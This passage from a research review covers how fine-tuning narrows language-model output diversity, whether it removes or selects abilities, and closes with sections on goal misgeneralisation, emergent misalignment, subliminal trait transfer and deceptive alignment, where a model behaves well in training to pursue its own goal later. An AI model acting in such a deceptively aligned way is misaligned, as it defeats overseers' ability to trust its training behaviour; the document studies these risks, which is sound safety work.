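where π is the model's probabilities for whole answers, π_ref is the reference model's, and β is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot bring any gain. This requires r(y) − β × log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] to have the same value for every answer y, where r(y) is the answer's reward. Solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

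π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt asks for a metaphor for time, and the reference model gives only three answers. "River" gets a reward of 1.1 and the other two get 1.0.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
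| river | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| thief | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.285 | 0.161 | 0.004 |
| weaver | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.190 | 0.108 | 0.003 |

The effect depends on the difference in reward divided by β. With β = 0.1, the reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of "river" against each other answer by e¹, or about 2.7. With β = 0.02, it multiplies them by e⁵, or about 148, so "river" largely displaces two answers that are almost as good.

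Rewarding two correct answers equally can also leave one much more common than the other. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 9% of the time, another correct answer 1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If training rewards both correct answers equally and eliminates the wrong ones, the correct answers end up at 90% and 10%, still nine to one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, therefore make a concentrated distribution the goal of training. They say a model can thus collapse even when the training algorithm works perfectly.

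*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues from the same formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability. This is strictly correct, but "weaver" in the last column would appear only about once in 370 answers.

According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the concentration comes from maximising the average reward, and the penalty only counteracts it. Without a penalty, the best strategy is to always give the answer with the highest reward. The paper proposes dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, which would make the probabilities proportional to the rewards (0.35, 0.32 and 0.32 in the example).

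Direct preference optimisation (DPO), another common method, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It derives from the same penalised objective, so its ideal solution has the same form.

### Why familiar answers get higher rewards

Zhang and colleagues offer a reason why "river" might get the higher reward in the first place. People tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency the researchers call typicality bias. They use the base model's log-probability for an answer as a measure of how familiar it is, and write the reward as

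r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

where r_true(y) is the answer's actual quality and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which is the same for all answers to a prompt and cancels out.) Inserting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their original probabilities to the power γ. If α is twice β, then γ = 3, and three equally good answers with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 end up at 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 after normalization.

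To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and checked whether people gave a higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. People tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

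This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that they do so regardless of quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more typical. The estimate of 0.57 also comes from log-probabilities averaged per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probabilities of whole answers, so the estimate cannot be put directly into the formula to predict how much a model will narrow.

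### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of just one joke. A collapsed model gives its most typical response to any request, and the most typical response to a request for five jokes is a varied list. Models asked for a US state kept answering California or Texas, but the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated for all 50 states were close to how often their names appear in a large pretraining corpus.

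The researchers used Tulu 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints from each stage of fine-tuning, to measure how much variety the method restores. They had the 70-billion-parameter version continue poems and scored variety as the average dissimilarity between the embeddings of its answers to the same prompt.

| Model and prompt | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning, ordinary prompt | 20.8% |
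| After DPO, ordinary prompt | 10.8% |
| After DPO, verbalized sampling | about 30% |

After DPO, the model kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity with the ordinary prompt and 66.8% with verbalized sampling, so verbalized sampling recovered about 56% of the diversity lost in fine-tuning. About 70% of the loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had trained on any preference data, so typicality bias could have contributed to that part only indirectly, for instance if the example answers came from models that had already learned from people's preferences.

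Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers at once. Human raters judged the variety of pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes scored 1.83 when the model wrote one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote several together, and 3.01 when it also stated their probabilities, as verbalized sampling requires. For stories, asking for several made almost no difference (2.74 and 2.76), but adding probabilities raised the score to 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling performed about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse.

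### Which stage of training removes variety

Earlier studies disagreed about which training stage was responsible for the loss of diversity. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, reduced diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a similar finding by Liu, that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced it. In Tulu 3, by contrast, most of the loss came at supervised fine-tuning.

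Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, investigated whether the training data could explain such differences. They compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family, all with 7 billion parameters and all descended from one base model:

- the base model itself
- three Think checkpoints, from a lineage that writes out its reasoning before it answers
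- three Instruct checkpoints, from a lineage that answers directly
- six RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning

The Think and Instruct lineages both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. For supervised fine-tuning, Think used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.

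The 15 tasks included summarising, programming, mathematics, following instructions, creative writing and questions about values. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, and Karouzos and colleagues removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers. Their main score was again the average dissimilarity between embeddings. The table gives changes as a share of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

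| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the data. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers, so examples from two similar teachers lead to a narrow range of outputs and leave little variety for DPO to remove. In Instruct, more variety remained after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO removed much of it.

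The two lineages were not independent, however. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its diversity, and restored about 40% of what was lost. Fine-tuning can therefore also widen a model's range of answers. But this design makes it hard to separate the effect of broader data from that of training a narrowed model again. It also weakens the researchers' suggestion that data affects when diversity disappears but not how much remains at the end, because the two lineages that ended with similar diversity share earlier training.

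Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, which should permit the most extreme concentration under the formula for the optimum, yet the RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity. This is probably because the formula describes the end point of unlimited training, while RL-Zero changed its models relatively little. They solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their rewards also covered particular skills and did not favor one story over another. Where the reward did apply, it could narrow answers considerably. In the Instruct lineage, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K.

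The narrowing affected meaning more than wording. In creative writing, a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while dissimilarity in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues computed the Vendi score, the effective number of different answers. Eight copies each of two completely unrelated answers would score 2. Across tasks, the score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. A judge model still preferred the fine-tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

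### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

Some loss of variety is desirable, because a model that stops making different mistakes gives more uniform answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured diversity once among all of a model's answers and once among only the correct ones. The share of the loss due to real narrowing is then

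(fall in diversity among correct answers) / (fall in diversity among all answers)

If diversity among all answers falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and diversity among correct answers falls from 0.20 to 0.10, half of the loss is real narrowing and the other half comes from removing mistakes.

| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57% to 64% |
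| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

The low figure for HumanEval may be misleading, because Think's correct programs were still very uniform when Karouzos and colleagues compared the programs' structure instead of their text embeddings. Creative writing and questions about values have no correct answers, so correct outputs can't be separated from incorrect ones. The figures therefore don't cover the tasks where a loss of variety could matter most.

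Narrowing also makes repeated attempts less useful. Sampling many answers and keeping the most frequent one is a common way to improve accuracy. On GSM8K, doing this with 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the same method lowered every model's accuracy because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

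### Similar answers from different companies' models

Different models also write similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as for a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, sampled 50 answers per request from each model, and compared the answers' embeddings by cosine similarity.

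For the 25 models the paper reports in detail, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our". In the study's best-known example, the researchers asked for a metaphor about time and plotted the answers in two dimensions. The answers formed two main groups, a large one built on "time is a river" and a smaller one on "time is a weaver".

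Jiang and colleagues did not establish the cause of the similarity. The models may have trained on similar text, learned from similar preferences, or trained on one another's outputs. The comparison covers finished chatbots, so it does not show how much of the similarity already existed in their base models.

### How much of the similarity survives a stricter test

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenged three of Jiang and colleagues' claims, beginning with the two groups of metaphors. They collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. They also labelled 2,150 answers from Jiang and colleagues' data.

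| Comparison | New answers | Original answers |
|---|---|---|
| river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

An answer can contain several comparisons, so the shares may overlap. Both sets have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, including thieves, sculptors and glaciers, rather than two main groups. Correcting the description hardly makes the models look more varied, since a single idea appears in at least four-fifths of the answers. Time was also an unusually favourable example, because individual models repeated themselves more on it than on any of the other eleven topics.

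Their second objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of 0.8 with too low a baseline, the 0.1 to 0.2 found between answers to unrelated requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the answers.

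| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | almost none |
| Same request, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, all pairs in the original study | – | 61% |

The last figure comes from a test that used a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the share with ordinary sampling was at least as high. Pairs in the original study therefore exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The effect remains under this stricter test, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggested. The lowest average similarities between different models, around 0.71, are no higher than expected for pairs with different ideas.

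The stricter baseline may be too high, because it comes from model-written answers, which could share a style that people's answers do not. "Time is a river" is also an old human metaphor, so only a comparison with people would settle how unusual the models are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

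They did reproduce one of the original measurements. Across their 15 models and 12 topics, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to interpret such numbers.

### Whether a different prompt can restore variety

Third, Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the claim that the remedy must come from training. The only change Jiang and colleagues had tested at inference (when someone uses the finished model) was min-p sampling, which adjusts how the software picks tokens. It left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the failure of one method does not rule out others, and that min-p had not been shown to increase variety. They quote a version of *Artificial Hivemind* that calls for solutions in training, but another version more cautiously describes sampling methods and training as parts of a broader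 remedy.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor. In the most effective one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. For one model, this raised the effective number of directions in which answers varied, from 17.4 to 28.9. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, many more answers became impossible to classify, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good.

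Karouzos and colleagues seem to contradict this when they conclude that changes at inference alone cannot solve the problem. But their evidence comes from a different intervention, in which they made the Think models skip their written reasoning and answer immediately. This restored almost no variety on any task and lowered accuracy by as much as 32 points.

| Change at inference | Models tested | Effect on variety |
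|---|---|---|
| Skipping the written reasoning | Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion parameters | almost none |
| Min-p sampling | 25 models | fewer near-identical answers, but most remain similar |
| Asking for originality | 15 commercial models | more varied embeddings, no clear increase in ideas |
| Asking for several answers with probabilities | Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters, on poems | recovers about 56% of the loss |

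These results are compatible. A model that skips its reasoning still gets the same request for one answer, and fine-tuning has already made a few answers to that request much more probable than the rest. When a prompt asks for five answers, the model's earlier answers become part of its input, so it can avoid repeating them. Training may also have narrowed its responses to such requests less. The experiment with skipped reasoning shows that the narrowing does not depend on the reasoning text, but it does not rule out a prompt that counteracts the narrowing.

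How much prompting helps probably depends on the model and the task. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from verbalized sampling as smaller ones, so the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models might benefit less than Tulu 3 did. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that changes to prompts and sampling were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and computer programs. People who ask a chatbot for a story without using these techniques will still get the narrowed selection, so Jiang and colleagues want developers to preserve variety during training as well.

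## Whether fine-tuning also narrows what is inside the model

A fine-tuned model that nearly always compares time to a river may have lost the ability to produce other metaphors, or it may still have that ability and rarely use it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights rather than in the format of its answers, but a change in the weights could have either effect. The removal hypothesis is that fine-tuning destroys the internal alternatives, while the selection hypothesis is that it leaves them in place and changes which one the model uses.

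| Test | Removal predicts | Selection predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the old ability from the activations with a probe | failure | success |
| Switching off a few neurons | no return of the ability | possible return |
| Training the ability again | about as slow as the first time | much faster |
| Sampling very many answers | the alternative never appears | it may appear occasionally |

Verbalized sampling recovers variety in a fine-tuned model's output, which suggests, at least for poems, that fine-tuning changes which outputs the model tends to produce rather than removing its ability to produce others. But fine-tuning may remove some abilities and leave others, and it may also add solutions that the base model never had.

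### Small changes on top of intact abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested these predictions on very small models. In one experiment, they pretrained a transformer to count letters in a string. Nearly all the counting examples asked for the number of a's, so the model hardly learned to count b's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings in which the b's always outnumbered the a's by one, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

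After this fine-tuning, the model no longer output the number of a's, but a linear probe could still recover it from the model's activations. Removing 5 to 15 neurons improved performance on the original task. Jain and colleagues call the small step added by fine-tuning a "wrapper". Wrappers were easiest to find at low learning rates, while higher rates changed the original computation more.

The researchers also used models trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned one to stop writing plot twists, then trained it to write them again, and compared it with one that had never seen twists in pretraining.

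| Steps of training on twists | Stories with a twist: model that had stopped writing them | Stories with a twist: model new to them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The first model relearned much faster, so fine-tuning had not erased everything it had learned about twists. But the whole ability may not have survived, because remnants of it could also speed up relearning. In the counting task, relearning was sometimes only modestly faster, taking about 3,000 steps compared with 4,500 for a model learning the task for the first time.

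### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

Later work compares the features of larger models, sometimes with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. It gives each feature one vector in each model. When the two are a base model and its chat-tuned version, a feature whose base-model vector has a length close to zero seems to exist only in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that in Gemma 2 2B the standard training method labelled many features as unique to the chat model when both models had them. A corrected method still found some features specific to the chat model, including some related to refusal, so chat training does not only reuse what the base model has.

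Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed features through training. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, and rewarded it for solving mathematics problems. They trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on activations pooled from the starting model and all its later checkpoints. Each feature therefore has the same direction at every step, and they did not have to match features between separate autoencoders.

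Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in the late layers. Features for arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and the starts of new paragraphs or steps became more active, while features for the things and units in a problem became less active. To test whether these changes explained the improvement, Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's activations.

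| Model | Correct answer in the required format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Before, with the directions added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Accuracy changed much less when Du and colleagues ignored the format of the answers, so most of the early gain came from writing answers in a format the checking program could read. But over another 2,000 training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They also found features that the model needed for arithmetic, but adding the directions for these features to the starting model's activations reproduced only a small part of the gain. Reinforcement learning apparently works in part by improving a process that unfolds as the model writes, which a fixed change to the activations cannot reproduce.

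### A change that is the same for every input

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, make a broader case for selection. If fine-tuning only selects an ability, they reason, it should change the activations in much the same way for every input. Let F(x) be the fine-tuned model's activation vector for input x minus the original model's, and let F̄ be the average of F(x) over many inputs. The part of the change that all inputs share is

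shared part = ‖F̄‖² / average of ‖F(x)‖²

If one input moves by (3, 1) and another by (3, −1), the average movement F̄ is (3, 0) and the shared part is 9/10, or 90%. If they move by (3, 1) and (−3, 1), F̄ is (0, 1) and the shared part is only 10%.

Gröger and colleagues fine-tuned 18 language models with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. Across 17 tests of knowledge and reasoning, an average of 83% of the correction was shared between inputs. Keeping only this shared part preserved 85% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Keeping only the part that varied between inputs preserved 61%, so that part could also produce much of the improvement.

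They then trained only one vector per layer, which the model adds to its activations for every input. Mean accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the vectors had about 40,000 trainable numbers, while LoRA had 9.2 million.

A constant vector can also store something new. Gröger and colleagues taught the models a letter cipher and an arbitrary table of words, neither of which the models could have known from pretraining, and the vectors worked as well as LoRA. They therefore count an ability as already present only if the vector also works on inputs it was not trained on.

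Checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B provide better evidence. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but a constant vector worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, a constant vector worked for 38 to 41. The vector seems to depend on an ability that pretraining had not yet produced at 9 billion tokens.

These experiments fine-tuned models on one narrow task at a time, while a commercial chatbot goes through several stages of fine-tuning on millions of examples. They also show how fine-tuning produces a desired ability, which is only indirect evidence about what happens to the model's other abilities.

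### Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions

Researchers disagree most about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, tested whether it enables models to solve new problems. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected value for that problem is

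pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for anyone who wants a single answer, although the base model can solve more of the problems.

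Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, mainly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read a base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Making the trained model's sampling more random did not close the gap.

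The result supports selection in one respect, since the base models could already solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. In a small test, Du and colleagues also found that a base model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 problems that the model had got right only after reinforcement learning.

The problems that models stopped solving after training look more like evidence that solutions were removed, though the solutions may only have become rare. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that training can commit to a wrong approach before it has sampled a rare correct one. If a correct solution has a 2% chance of appearing in each attempt, it has only about a 15% chance of appearing in eight attempts, so training often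 has no correct attempt to reward.

### Evidence for new solutions

Several studies dispute the claim that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the base model. *ProRL* (2025) reports that prolonged training extends the set of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, which hid the gain in the overall pass@256 score.

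Models that use tools provide further evidence. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave search agents 64 attempts at questions that required comparisons. After reinforcement learning, the agents could solve five new problems but could no longer solve one. After supervised fine-tuning, they gained three and lost seven. These numbers are too small to rule out luck. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent scored higher with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. This is a large improvement, but sixteen attempts may be too few to show what the base model can do. In Yue and colleagues' tests, base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

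*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that on some programming tasks, models made almost no progress for a long time and then improved abruptly. The paper interprets this as reinforcement learning finding a new procedure. The same pattern could arise if the base model already produced the procedure very rarely. Training would make little progress until enough successes had occurred, and each success would then make further ones more likely.

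The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with its length. If a solution has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 98%, the model completes the solution 36% of the time. Training would then have given the model a new ability in practice, by making an apparently impossible problem solvable, even though it only improved steps the model already knew.

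### Specialists close to the pretrained weights

If pretraining already provides most of what fine-tuning needs, useful variants of a model might be easy to find. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) looked for them by adding small random numbers to all the weights of pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. These changes rarely improved performance on a task in the small models, but did so much more often in the larger ones.

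The improved models were specialists. A change that helped with mathematics might make the model worse at chemistry, and this specialisation also increased with model size. The possible specialists near one set of weights can therefore become more varied even if large models become more alike, because each large model may have a similar collection of many specialists nearby.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They generated up to 5,000 random variants, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and chose each answer by a vote among them. The method mostly matched or outperformed standard reinforcement learning given the same amount of training computation. But the standard methods gave only one answer per problem in the main comparison, and they also improved considerably when they voted over several. Much of the gain also came from formatting. On school mathematics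 with a 3-billion-parameter model, 19.0% of all test problems became correct only because the format was fixed, and 12.3% because the model corrected a wrong answer.

Gröger and colleagues explain the specialists as random changes that happen to activate an existing ability. They measured how far they could rescale or rotate a trained vector before it lost half its effect. Abilities that tolerated larger changes were easier to find by random search, with a rank correlation of 0.43. This supports their explanation, although only 8 of their 18 models yielded any specialists for the behaviours they tested.

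### What models from the same base share

Models fine-tuned from the same base often remain similar enough for researchers to average their weights. In *Model Soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged image classifiers fine-tuned with different settings, and the result was often more accurate than the best individual model. Gröger and colleagues found a similar result for their constant vectors. When they trained the same behaviour twice with different seeds, even the worst point on a straight line between the two solutions typically kept 99% of the improvement. But averaging does not always work, since some of the BERT models that Juneja and colleagues compared had loss barriers between them despite sharing a base.

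Models that share the same starting weights can also pass traits to one another through apparently unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl its favourite animal in more than 60% of answers, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built on different base models.

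A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and fine-tuning changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by approximately JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to copy these outputs, using squared error, its weights change by

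student's change = η × JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number. The inner product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the training data are about. For example, if J is (1, 2) and Δ is (3, 0), the student changes by η × (3, 6), which includes a move in the teacher's direction. If the student starts from other weights, its own J can be quite different and the argument no longer applies.

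Fine-tuning one model on different data can also produce similar internal changes. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on other subjects too. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction from the activations of one such version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Removing the same direction from versions trained on other harmful data greatly reduced their misaligned behaviour. A natural explanation is that the versions used a direction already present in the model they all started from, though a shared effect of the training data could also contribute.

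### Variety within a model and between models

If fine-tuning mainly selects among solutions the model already has, a chatbot's answers show less variety than the model contains. Prompts, small changes to the activations or further training may recover some of that variety. The pass@k results set a practical limit, because a solution the model could still produce is of little use if it has become extremely rare.

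Because fine-tuning works by selection, it may also leave differences between base models intact. Two models trained to prefer the same metaphor may still produce it in different ways internally. Refusal patterns depend measurably on the pretraining run. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.984 between the refusal patterns of models fine-tuned from the same run, and 0.811 when the runs differed but used the same data.

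Models of different ancestry may still organise behaviours in similar ways. In each of 14 instruction-tuned models, Gröger and colleagues trained a constant vector for each of 75 behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or adopting a persona. They then ranked the angles between each model's vectors and compared the rankings across models. The average correlation between models from different families was 0.64, and it was higher for more capable pairs. CKA did not rise with capability, which fits the finding by You and colleagues that models' representations increasingly match in which items are related, but much less in the exact distances between them.

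Chatbots fine-tuned from one base model may give answers that differ in style and subject, but they share most of the internal structure formed in pretraining, including its weaknesses. A group of them therefore has less internal variety than the number of chatbots suggests. Chatbots from separate pretraining runs can differ more internally, even when their answers are nearly the same.

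## Whether differences between training runs matter for safety

Safety testers can try only a small share of the inputs a model will receive after release, so underspecification can hide unsafe behaviour from them. It also means that research findings about one model may not hold for another trained on the same data with the same methods.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The clearest examples come from simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play CoinRun, a game in which it runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored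 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can do more harm than one that gets stuck. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that it can happen even when the designers specify the reward correctly. The CoinRun agent, for instance, earned a reward only for reaching the coin.

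*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that some improvements in capability can make the problem worse, since an agent that plans with a more accurate picture of the world reaches the wrong goal more efficiently. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model from OpenAI, competently answered questions its developers had not intended it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. The paper relays a conjecture that the model did so because it had learned the wrong goal, rather than because the rewards were faulty.

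The wrong goals in Langosco and colleagues' games appeared consistently across several random seeds, so agreement between runs did not mean that the agents had learned the right goal. More varied training helped, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Variety helped less in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese. The agent kept heading for the upper right corner until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large region.

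### When the seed decides the goal

In other cases, the seed does change the goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze.

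The researchers began with 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. Most of these agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents chose it and others still chose the gem. Most could navigate as well as before.

The explanation lies in how the agents receive images, as separate grids of red, green and blue brightness.

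| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

In training, an agent can find the yellow line equally well through the red or the green grid. It learns to use one of them arbitrarily, and the choice can change with the seed. An agent that relies on the green grid tends to choose the green line, because in that grid it looks exactly like the line from training. An agent that relies on the red grid goes to the gem, because the green line has a brightness of zero there.

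This explanation is incomplete. An agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, and some agents fitted no simple pattern. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. They ask whether frontier models could also have rare behaviours that depend on luck in training, and warn that an explanation of one model's behaviour may not hold after retraining. Their agents had only one narrow task, though, and training on varied text should resolve many more such ambiguities.

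### Deceptive alignment under high and low path dependence

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger considered the more serious case of a deceptively aligned model, which has a goal of its own and behaves well in training because this helps it achieve that goal later. During training, it behaves the same as a model that has the intended goal. Whether training produces one or the other therefore depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that favour one solution over others that perform equally well.

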